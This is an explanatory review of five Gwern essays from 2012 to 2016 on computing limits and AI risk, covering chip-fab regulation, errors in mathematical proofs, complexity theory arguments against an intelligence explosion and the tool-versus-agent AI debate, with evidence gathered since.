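# Gwern's early essays on computing limits and AI risk, 2012 to 2016

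## What are these essays, and what background do they need?

Gwern Branwen is the pen name of an essayist who has run the personal website gwern.net since about 2010. Between roughly 2012 and 2016, Gwern published five essays there that bear on how powerful artificial intelligence could become, how soon, and how safely. *Slowing Moore’s Law* is about the factories that make computer chips, and *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* is about how often accepted proofs turn out to be wrong. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* catalogues things that can run programs although nobody designed them to, such as image formats and a trading-card game. *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to people who think mathematics will keep AI weak, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to people who hope to keep AI safe by limiting it to giving advice.

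The essays are not a series, and dozens of unrelated projects came between the first and the last. They share the question of whether physical, mathematical or design limits make advanced AI slow to arrive, weak, or safe. Gwern's answer is mostly no, though Gwern thinks governments could create a limit through chips if they wanted one. The essays on proofs and on accidental computers address the question indirectly, by considering how often people are wrong about the limits they rely on. For example, an engineer may be sure that a file format can only describe pictures, or a physicist may have calculated that an experiment cannot destroy the world.

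### The writer and the audience

AI was one of Gwern's many interests. In October 2013, when Gwern posted the chip essay to Hacker News (a discussion site popular with programmers), that month's *Changelog* on Gwern's own site was mostly about the closure of the online drug market Silk Road and some tests of font sizes and page colours. Gwern writes as a widely read outsider and admits it, describing the essay on proofs as the work of a "non-mathematician looking at mathematics largely as a black box" and its evidence as anecdotal. Still, Gwern rates the AI material as important. *About This Website* explains a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a page's topic matters, and one of the examples of a 10 is "evolutionary pressures towards autonomous AI".

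The essays' first readers came largely from LessWrong, a community blog about clear thinking and the dangers of AI, where members wrote posts, voted on them and debated them in the comments. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009. GreaterWrong, another website for reading the same posts, has an index for the days around New Year 2016 that lists meetups in San Francisco and Washington alongside an essay on safety engineering and AI alignment. Its index for late August 2016 lists an open thread with 119 comments, a post on what could go wrong when an AI learns human values only approximately, a post about life on the planet Proxima b, and Gwern's yearly list of new writing. These readers had been discussing superintelligent machines for years, so Gwern rarely explains the vocabulary.

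### Dates and titles

Those yearly lists are the best evidence for the early dates. *Recent updates to gwern.net (2012-2013)* covers 477 days of work, and a link in *Recent updates to gwern.net (2011)* dates it to 18 March 2013. The 2012-2013 list includes the chip essay, then subtitled "Why You Might Want To and How You Would Do It", and a catalogue of "Turing-completeness in surprising places". So Gwern wrote both between late November 2011 and March 2013. The chip essay still had that subtitle when gwern (2013) posted it to Hacker News in October 2013; the present one is the milder "How It Could Happen". The catalogue had its current name by 2 October 2015, when another Hacker News user, kushti (2015), linked to it. *2016 News*, Gwern's newsletter summary of that year, links to the other two AI essays. The date of the essay on proofs is the least certain of the five.

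| Essay | Earlier title | First date | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowing Moore’s Law* | Same title, with the subtitle "Why You Might Want To and How You Would Do It" | By March 2013 | Advanced chip factories are so few and so expensive that governments could delay whole brain emulation by regulating them. |
| *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* | – | About 2012 | Proofs contain errors often enough to cap anyone's confidence that a catastrophe is vanishingly unlikely. |
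| *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* | "Turing-completeness in surprising places" | By March 2013 | Systems that nobody meant as computers can often run any program, which makes them hard to secure. |
| *Complexity no Bar to AI* | – | 2016 | The steep growth in the difficulty of some problems does not show that AI will have only small effects. |
| *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* | – | 2016 | AI that acts will beat AI that only advises, in usefulness and in intelligence. |

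Both 2016 essays are replies. The complexity essay mainly responds to two blog posts by the writer Ramez Naam, "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" and a mathematical follow-up. The tool-AI essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed "tool" AI as the natural and safer form of the technology. Gwern mistakenly dates Karnofsky's essay to May 2013. It came out in 2012, the year given in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a later LessWrong post on how the proposal fared.

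### Pages that keep changing

Anyone who opens these essays today is reading something other than what LessWrong read. Gwern does not treat an essay as finished when it goes online. The remedy for procrastination in *About This Website* is never to start: "Merely have perpetual drafts, which one tweaks from time to time." By November 2022 the site's files had gone through more than 16,600 recorded sets of changes. In *Gwern’s 2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* Gwern describes publishing as just another edit. The date at the top of a page is the date of the last meaningful change, so it is no help in finding out when an argument first appeared. (Gwern does keep the full revision history, in the version-control program git.)

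Some of the additions are easy to spot. On the tool-AI page, Gwern now discusses GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, four years after the essay. The complexity page points to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's 2020 program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The essay on proofs quotes Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book also published in 2020. The catalogue of accidental computers has an entry that begins "As of February 2026".

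This matters most for the forecasts, because a sentence that looks prophetic for 2016 may date from 2019. From here on, "a later addition" marks a passage that Gwern must have written after the essay's first date, because it mentions something more recent. Passages without that label are probably old, but any that mention nothing datable could have been written at almost any time.

### The ideas the essays take for granted

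*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that is as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. A program would qualify if it could learn bookkeeping one week and contract law the next, but not if all it could do was beat every grandmaster at chess.

Gwern considers two routes to it. Programmers might write such a system from scratch, or they might copy one that already works. The second route is *whole brain emulation*, which means running a detailed simulation of a particular human brain on a computer. If someone emulated a violinist's brain accurately enough, the program should know the violinist's repertoire and remember the lessons. Gwern describes the engineering as fairly straightforward but the computing power required as enormous. Estimates of that requirement were very uncertain, and those in the chip essay range from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second.

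The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from the possibility that either kind of AI might go on to do AI research itself. (Gwern and Naam usually write "the Singularity", a looser term for the same thing.) In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes it as the claim that self-improving AI systems would quickly surpass the average person by orders of magnitude. He thinks the assumptions about growth behind this claim lack support, and the timeline depends heavily on them. If an AI needs twelve months to design a better successor, the successor needs six months to design the next one, and the time keeps halving, all the redesigns fit inside two years. If the first redesign still takes twelve months, but each improvement is harder to find and takes twice as long as the one before, the first five take thirty-one years.

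An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would qualify, but one that killed a tenth of humanity would not if the survivors could rebuild.

*Moore's law* is the observed regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, though people also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that the original forecast, one doubling a year from 1965 to 1975, held up. Ten doublings multiply the count by 1,024. Later versions allowed more time for each doubling; at one every two years, the same gain takes two decades. Each doubling depends on *chip fabs*, the factories that manufacture semiconductor chips, so fabs matter to anyone trying to predict when brain emulation might arrive.

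More computing power helps a great deal with some problems and hardly at all with others. *Computational complexity* is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, which computer scientists call *n*. Putting a list of *n* items in order takes roughly *n* log *n* steps with a good method. Trying every possible combination of *n* on-off switches takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *n* the two are not far apart, but the gap opens quickly:

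| Size (*n*) | *n* log *n* steps | 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps | Time for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 86 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 213 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 354 | about 1.2 quintillion | 37 years |

Faster hardware and tidier code change only the *constant factor*, the part of the running time that does not depend on input size. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can sort a list several hundred times longer, but the switch-flipping method gains only about ten more switches. Naam's case against an intelligence explosion starts from this contrast.

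A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The usual example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With ten cities there are 181,440 possible tours, and with twenty there are about 61 quadrillion. Nobody knows a method that is both fast and exact for every possible map. (Gwern writes at one point of such problems becoming NP-hard as the data increases. That is loose: the label belongs to the problem in general, and a map with five cities is easy.)

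A system is *Turing-complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete by design. PowerPoint turned out to be Turing-complete too, because its animations can be linked to work as a general-purpose computer, as long as a person keeps clicking the one active trigger. A Turing-complete system can still be very slow. A slide show could in theory run a chess engine, but it would take an impractically long time to choose a move.

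The last few terms concern how AI systems learn and what people let them do. In *supervised learning*, engineers train a model to predict the right output from a fixed set of examples. A model trained on a million past car journeys and their durations learns to estimate how long a new journey will take. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, and its trainers reward the results. For example, it picks a route, gets a higher score for arriving early, and slowly shifts towards routes that score well. A reinforcement learner partly chooses its own data, because it only learns about the roads it tries.

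A *Tool AI* only returns information or advice, leaving every action to people. Karnofsky's example, which Gwern reuses, is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it. An *Agent AI* chooses and carries out actions itself to reach a goal, as a self-driving car does when it takes you to the airport. An *Oracle AI* only answers questions, and people usually imagine it sealed off from the world, like a machine in a locked room that takes typed questions and prints replies. Oracles are similar to tools, but the emphasis is on isolating them, whereas Karnofsky thought a tool would not need isolation because it would have no aims of its own.

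"Supervised learning" and "reinforcement learning" describe how a system learned, while "tool" and "agent" describe what it does in use. Gwern sometimes runs the two distinctions together, pairing supervised learning with tools and reinforcement learning with agents. That pairing fitted most of the systems people were arguing about in 2016, but it did not fit GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. In a later addition to the tool-AI essay, Gwern remarks that GPT-3 could still play the part of an agent well enough to make a worry that had seemed "mostly theoretical" look real.

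## Could chip regulation delay AI, and how far can proofs about rare risks be trusted?

### From software back to the fab

*Slowing Moore's Law* argues that emulating a brain would take enormous computing power, which will only become available if Moore's law continues. Moore's law depends on mass production in ever more advanced chip fabs, which are few, expensive and within reach of governments. If all of this is true, a coalition of states could postpone brain emulation by regulating fabs.

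There is strong evidence that chip factories are few and expensive. When Gwern was writing, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty firms could make chips with the old 130-nanometre process, but only five could use the newest processes, at 22 or 20 nanometres. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2012 money. Regulation might scatter production among smaller plants, but Gwern thinks that would still serve the regulator's purpose. The more chips a manufacturer has made, the better and more cheaply it can make them, so a scattered industry would produce more expensive chips and improve them more slowly.

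Gwern asked specifically whether chip regulation could delay brain emulation, which needs raw computing power. AI written from scratch might need as much, or far less if programmers found shortcuts that evolution had missed. Slower hardware would therefore make it more likely that AI written from scratch arrived first, so anyone who fears that kind more has no reason to want chip regulation.

Gwern does not claim that anyone should want chip regulation. Slower economic growth also kills people, Gwern notes, and justifying the policy would take a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here". In the Hacker News thread on *Slowing Moore's Law*, one reader complained that some 8,000 words rested on a single sentence about the dangers of emulation. Gwern replied that only about 100 words concerned the motive, and that an Intel shareholder's worries would have served equally well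 as a motive.

### The Thai floods

Nobody had ever tried to slow Moore's law on purpose, so Gwern looked at accidents. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck the hub of a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. Before then, by Gwern's reckoning, the price of storage had halved every twelve months. Afterwards it roughly doubled. In August 2012, with a three-terabyte drive at $150, Gwern assumed that the old rate of halving would resume from there, and published four forecasts. All four were too optimistic:

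| Date | Predicted gigabytes per dollar | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

In March 2011, before the floods, Gwern had bought a drive at about 29 gigabytes per dollar. So in almost three and a half years the deal improved by about an eighth, when the old trend would have made it ten times better. (A LessWrong commenter who saw no reason for 2013 prices to be above the old trend did even worse than Gwern.)

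Gwern first read the price jump after the floods as a two-year setback, but later found another explanation for the stagnation that followed. Mergers had reduced the industry from scores of manufacturers to three, which had less reason to undercut one another. The backup company Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, also pointed to the mergers and to customers' move from desktop computers to tablets. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, but only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. The flooded factories reopened in 2012, so the floods can hardly explain a sluggish market five years later. The floods caused the spike, but the mergers explain the long stagnation at least as well, so the case is weak evidence that one shock can change a technology's long-term trend.

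### Would governments do it?

Gwern cites nuclear weapons as a precedent for deliberately restraining a technology. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1964. When Gwern wrote, only eight did, and the newer nuclear states' bombs were crude compared with American and Russian designs. Gwern concludes that states can suppress the cutting edge of a technology much more easily than its decades-old basics. For nuclear weapons to follow something like Moore's law, North Korea would have to keep doubling the power of its bombs until they exceeded any the superpowers ever built.

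A reader on LessWrong, where the essay drew 89 comments, pointed out a weakness in this argument. The non-proliferation treaty let the five states that already had the bomb keep it, so it suited the powers that had to enforce it. A chip treaty would require the leading chipmaking countries to give up their own progress, which makes it more like an agreement to cut carbon emissions. Gwern replied that advancing the frontier of chipmaking is even harder than building a bomb. That addresses the risk from rogue states, but not the commenter's concern about whether the leading countries would restrain themselves.

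Gwern also saw only a remote chance that China would consent to chip regulation, since its government's chief mandate was economic growth and it saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. The architect of China's Loongson processor expected to match Intel by about 2031, and brain emulation might not be feasible until the 2040s. By then, all the important fabs could be Chinese.

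Gwern rejects terrorism as futile and is nearly certain that no state will ever attack chip fabs to delay AI. Some LessWrong readers still thought the original summary endorsed terrorism, and one reportedly left the site over it. Gwern rewrote the summary to rule out terrorism at the start.

Other commenters questioned the economics and the aim. One thought fabs were cheap compared with what customers would pay for chips, so the industry could absorb large losses. Gwern replied that Intel's most expensive processors sold for only about $1,000. Specialised AI chips have since sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the commenter was right about demand. Another noted that better computers also help against other dangers, such as epidemics. A third expected engineered AI to arrive before brain emulation with or without a policy, and so far engineered AI is ahead.

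### The test since 2022

The United States has since used the kind of chip regulation that Gwern described, but to stay ahead of China rather than to delay AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, though it has both tightened and loosened the rules over time. American companies still buy all the chips they can get. The controls do confirm that the supply chain is narrow enough for a government to restrict.

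Smugglers also get around the export controls. In 2012 a LessWrong commenter had ridiculed the idea of a black market in processors, asking who would want forbidden hardware. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Smuggling is a bigger problem for export controls than for Gwern's scheme, which would stop the chips from being made, since nobody can smuggle a fab. But after four years of controls the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, so any delay the policy has caused is modest.

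Better software is the larger difficulty for chip regulation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory that bought no new chips for three years could match its old results with 1/216 of the computing. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, gives less than a threefold gain over the same period. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do.

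Chips still matter. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so a freeze on chips would slow software progress too. Gwern expected a freeze to favour AI written from scratch, but language models are AI of that kind and turned out to need enormous numbers of chips, so it would slow them as well. Regulating fabs would probably delay AI today, but the length of the delay depends on how far software can advance on existing chips, which nobody has measured.

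### Two ways for a proof to be wrong

Gwern had another reason for not arguing that slower chips would be good. *Slowing Moore's Law* remarks that even mathematical proofs have "non-trivial error rates", so an economic or legal argument must be less reliable. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* develops this point by distinguishing bad proofs of true claims from false claims that people believe. Gwern finds the first kind of error much more common.

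Editors preparing the collected papers of David Hilbert, one of the great mathematicians of the early twentieth century, found so many mistakes that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. After three years, nearly every theorem still stood without major changes. The exception was a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Ralph Boas, a former editor of the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly thought that most of the new results it covered were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong.

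These are anecdotes, as the essay admits, and figures that sound more reliable often aren't. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport withdrew a claim he had made in several talks, that about a third of published mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. He should have said incorrect proofs *or* theorems, and so had conflated the two kinds of error that Gwern distinguishes. His evidence was the reviews that one mathematician, George Bergman, had written.

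Mathematicians sometimes hold false beliefs, and these can come in clusters. The Kervaire invariant is a number, 0 or 1, attached to certain smooth shapes in many dimensions. Topologists had long expected shapes with the value 1 in an endless series of dimensions (2, 6, 14, 30, 62, 126, 254 and so on) and had built further conjectures on that expectation. Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel (2009), in *On the non-existence of elements of Kervaire invariant one*, ruled out 254 and everything beyond it but left 126 open. Lin, Wang and Xu (2024), in *On the Last Kervaire Invariant Problem*, proved that such shapes do exist in dimension 126, as they do in the five lower dimensions of the series.

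Strictly, that was a mistaken hunch, since nobody had an accepted proof of the endless series. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science until AI systems refuted it in October 2026, was also a mistaken hunch. A theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1990 is a purer case of a mistaken proof. Carlos Simpson produced evidence against it in 1998, but according to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*, Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013. He then found that it held in all the difficult cases and failed in the simple one, which he and Kapranov hadn't bothered to check.

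### From bad proofs to rare catastrophes

A wrong theorem in topology hurts nobody, but physicists have also used long calculations to show that an experiment will not destroy the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument. The full probability is then

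P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 333 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster. The first term, for a sound argument, stays at about one in a billion. The second, for a flawed argument, is 1/333 × 1/1,000, or about 3 in a million. The true risk is therefore about 3,000 times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

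The 1 in 333 figure has a basis in a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. The analysis took about 30 steps to estimate the risk at below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues note that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%. The collider's safety case also contained a flaw. It relied on the Earth having survived cosmic rays, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if cosmic rays had destroyed it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

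That is an error of the Hilbert kind, where the argument was bad but the conclusion was still true. Such cases affect the least well-supported number in the formula, the 1 in 1,000 risk if the argument fails. If most broken arguments still have true conclusions, a broken safety argument is usually no sign of danger. If the risk after a failed argument is also one in a billion, the total goes back to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what the number should be, but they argue that anyone who wants to use a tiny one has to justify it, which seems fair when the planet is at stake.

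If a second, independent argument also has a 1 in 333 chance of failing, both arguments fail together about once in 111,000 times, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 100 million.

Allowing for errors in an argument can raise or lower its risk estimate, depending on where the estimate starts, though Gwern's essay treats errors as usually lowering it. Allowing for a flaw raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure would be higher. The same formula should make people less sure of near-certain disaster. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at 99%, has a 10% chance of being wrong, and would leave a 20% risk if it were, the combined estimate is 91%.

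### What machine checking can fix

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew on the essay in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). One example is a digital signature scheme that its designers had proved secure. Other researchers broke it easily because the four-page proof contained an error that nobody had caught. A correct proof can also be about the wrong thing. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking a certain cipher was as hard as factoring a large number, but an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message could get around that difficulty. Muehlhauser expected any proof that an AI was friendly to face the same two problems. Friendliness also seemed much harder to specify than security or safety, because specifying it takes a good deal of philosophy, which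 Muehlhauser thought people were notoriously bad at.

Computers can now check large numbers of papers for the first problem. Igor Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used AI models to referee more than 37,000 mathematics papers and reported errors in 9.6% of those on numerical analysis. One reason for caution about the numbers is that for category theory, an abstract field, Rivin first reported no errors in 93 papers and then 6.1% in 3,720, and the longer version still contains both rates. The system also flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but in four of them the AI's own mathematics was wrong as well. Rivin doesn't give an overall count of how many errors were false theorems and how many were faulty proofs, and Gwern's argument depends on that breakdown.

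*Proof assistants* are much stricter. These programs, such as Lean, check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Voevodsky began using one after realising that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument by a trusted author. A bug in the checker could still let an invalid proof through, but the checker's core can be small enough for people to inspect closely.

Someone still has to translate the mathematics into a form the machine can check. A mathematician formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean describes one mishap in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Two AI models had written an exposition of some classic papers that garbled a standard construction, and the mathematician read it without spotting anything wrong. Another AI tool then found a counterexample to one of the exposition's claims.

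Checking calculations by computer would remove only part of the chance that an argument about a rare risk is wrong. Ord and colleagues split a scientific argument into its theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, together they make up the 0.3% in the collider example. Perfect checking of the calculations would lower that to 0.2%, and the risk from 3 in a million to 2 in a million. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, an error that checking their arithmetic in Lean would not have caught.

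## Do theorems about computation limit what machines can do?

### The case for weak AI

The case for regulating chip fabs depends on more computing power producing more capable AI. In two posts first published on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, Ramez Naam doubted that the gains would come quickly. Hertling (2014) replied to the posts in February of that year in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*.

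*The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, by Naam, argues from chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet exact calculations are still infeasible for systems with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations take four times as long when the problem doubles in size. If designing a mind is like that, each improvement is harder than the last, and self-improvement soon stalls. Naam also regards companies as superhuman designers that already exist. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones, and this has produced steady progress but no explosion.

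Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, used complexity theory to make a point about jobs. Myhrvold (2018), in *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, notes that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and infers that people who work at the boundary of such problems will stay employed. (He does expect machines to become smarter than people one day, but not in the foreseeable future.)

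Gwern replies that Go is hard in this theoretical sense, yet computers beat people at it anyway. A theorem about what computers cannot do quickly plausibly applies to brains as well, so it gives people no advantage. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours. A reader in the Hacker News thread on *Complexity no Bar to AI* objected that the hardness results for Go concern boards of unlimited size and don't apply to the fixed board that people use. The objection is correct, so Go fails as a counterexample, but it also shows how little we can learn from such theorems about problems of a practical size.

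Neither sceptic wrote out a complete argument, so *Complexity no Bar to AI* supplies one:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Such tasks are solvable only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
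5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

So a single AI would change little. If many small effects also add up to a small total, all AIs together would change little too. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the five premises, but considers each of them questionable or false.

### Gwern's replies

The theorems about NP-hard problems concern methods that give exact answers for every possible input, and people rarely need such methods. By 2007, a travelling-salesman tour of 1,904,711 cities was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a 10,000-kilometre trip, that is less than five extra kilometres. A program can also exploit whatever is special about its usual inputs, or its owners can change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on the floor for a warehouse robot with poor vision to follow.

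Gwern does not separately address the claim that hard tasks are solvable only when small, but similar examples are evidence against it. One planning program solved a logic puzzle with 1.46 million true-or-false variables and 141 million conditions, even though trying every combination becomes hopeless at about a hundred variables.

Even if two agents face the same steep growth in difficulty, one may have much better code and hardware. Gwern thinks this could let it handle problems several times larger, a substantial difference, and a powerful agent can also acquire more computers. How much this helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a thousandfold speed-up allows problems about 32 times larger. If the work doubles with each added item, as it does with the on-off switches, the gain is tiny. Pointing to faster hardware is therefore a good reply mainly where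 an approximation has already removed the exponential growth.

Small improvements can bring large rewards. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an extra 1% a year can make an investor a billionaire. Gwern also notes that humans have 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as cats, and control the planet, even though each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. In the essay's parable, one worm assures another that a creature with many more than their 302 neurons would gain almost nothing from the extra ones, and a week later builders pave over their manure heap. But some improvements do bring only small rewards. A Hacker News reader asked how much it would matter if image recognition started with a 1% error rate and halved it every year.

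Gwern uses a chess match to show how advantages add up over time. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−476/400</sup>), or 0.94 per game. Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game, which gives Komodo a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

That figure ignores draws, which count as half a point. A score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88% of games, draws 12% and never loses. It would then fail to win the match only if all five games were drawn, so its chances would rise to 99.998%. A more serious problem is that Carlsen earned his rating against people and Komodo mostly against other programs, so the 476-point gap is not a reliable measure. The gap is also large, and smaller advantages can take many more games to accumulate. A player who wins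 55% of games, with no draws, wins a five-game match only 59% of the time and needs a 101-game match to reach 84%.

The last reply is that AI programs can be copied in large numbers. Training a human world champion at Go takes at least 15 years and a pool of millions of children, whereas anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. Gwern finds it hard to believe that billions of human-level minds running on cheap hardware would change little, even if none of them could solve a harder problem than a person can.

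### Naam's model in numbers

Naam's second post includes a chart of how an AI's intelligence would grow if it kept designing its successor. Neither he nor Gwern writes out an equation, but a simple one reproduces his figures. It assumes that building a mind of ability *y* takes work proportional to *y*<sup>2</sup>, and that a designer of ability *x* with a fixed computing budget does work proportional to *x*. In the chart, a designer of ability 1 can build an AI of ability 2, so *y*<sup>2</sup> = 4*x*. That first AI then builds one of ability 2.83, which is 41% better, and the second builds one of ability 3.36, which is 19% better. The series approaches 4, twice the ability of the first AI. Naam's post gives improvements of 40% and then 19%, and an overall doubling.

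Other assumptions, with ability 1 still building ability 2, give very different results:

| Difficulty of building ability *y* | Computing budget | First four abilities | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *y* | Fixed | 1, 2, 4, 8 | None |
| Proportional to *y*<sup>1.1</sup> | Fixed | 1, 2, 3.76, 6.66 | 2,048 |
| Proportional to *y*<sup>2</sup> | Fixed | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 | 4 |
| Exponential in *y* | Fixed | 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99 | 3.15 |
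| Proportional to *y*<sup>2</sup> | Doubles each round | 1, 2, 4, 8 | None |

Gwern argues that an intelligence explosion would matter as long as it stopped well above human ability. Even the ceiling of 4 is four times the ability of the whole team that built the first AI. The budget matters just as much. If it doubles each round, difficulty that grows with the square no longer slows the AI down. But by the tenth round the AI needs 512 times its original budget, and whether it could get that much depends on money and chips, which complexity theory does not cover. Naam acknowledges that his chart leaves out hardware improvements from Moore's law.

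The version of Naam's post that Gwern quotes gives a different figure, saying that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers can design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern calls this senseless, because the AI could copy itself. The figure follows if a team of ability 1 can build only its equal, since an AI of ability 2 can then build one of ability 1.41, or 71% of its own. But such a team could never have built the AI of ability 2. Naam dropped the figure when he updated the post.

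As another Hacker News reader pointed out about the whole debate, nobody has a mathematical definition of intelligence. This weakens all these numbers, because without a definition nobody knows what "ability 2" means or how the difficulty of a conversation, for example, grows with its length.

### What is left of the sceptics' case

Gwern's replies refute the argument that complexity theory makes AI weak, but they do not establish that extra intelligence brings large returns, which could be small for other reasons. Gwern concludes only that complexity classes offer "little guidance", and that anyone who uses them to argue for limits on AI must show how computing resources affect performance and how performance affects economic or military results. Anyone predicting an intelligence explosion must also show this.

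Some LessWrong readers thought Gwern went too far in dismissing complexity. One pointed out that knowing how the work grows with the size of the problem is good evidence that sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, even though there are exceptions. The member who had shared the essay had called such knowledge approximately no evidence at all, but withdrew the claim. Another reader noticed that Gwern wrongly uses quantum computers as an example when discussing constant factors. Their constant factors are terrible, and their advantage is that the work grows more slowly for certain problems.

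Hacker News readers suggested limits that would apply even if most tasks were easy. An AI that must learn from physical experiments has to wait for them, and thinking faster would not get a particle accelerator built any sooner. A single essential step that stays difficult could also hold up everything else, and Gwern's examples of easy approximations don't rule that out.

Past progress also offers evidence of diminishing returns. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's paper cites a finding that exponentially better hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistors per chip rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad sees no sign that intelligence rose nearly as much. In chess and Go, however, the gains are measured in rating points, and each extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning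 by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

### Evidence since 2016

Naam cited protein folding as one example of a problem that had remained hard despite decades of growth in computing power. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins well enough to be useful, and the company released about 200 million predicted structures. AlphaFold 2 gets around the hard problem in a way Gwern had described. It does not solve the exact equations, and it does not need to handle every conceivable protein, since living things mostly use ones that fold reliably.

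Gwern had also warned that some supposed limits rest on unproved conjectures. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the hypothesis set a minimum running time of 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for *n* variables, where *c* is a positive constant. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, because the exponent in its running time grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

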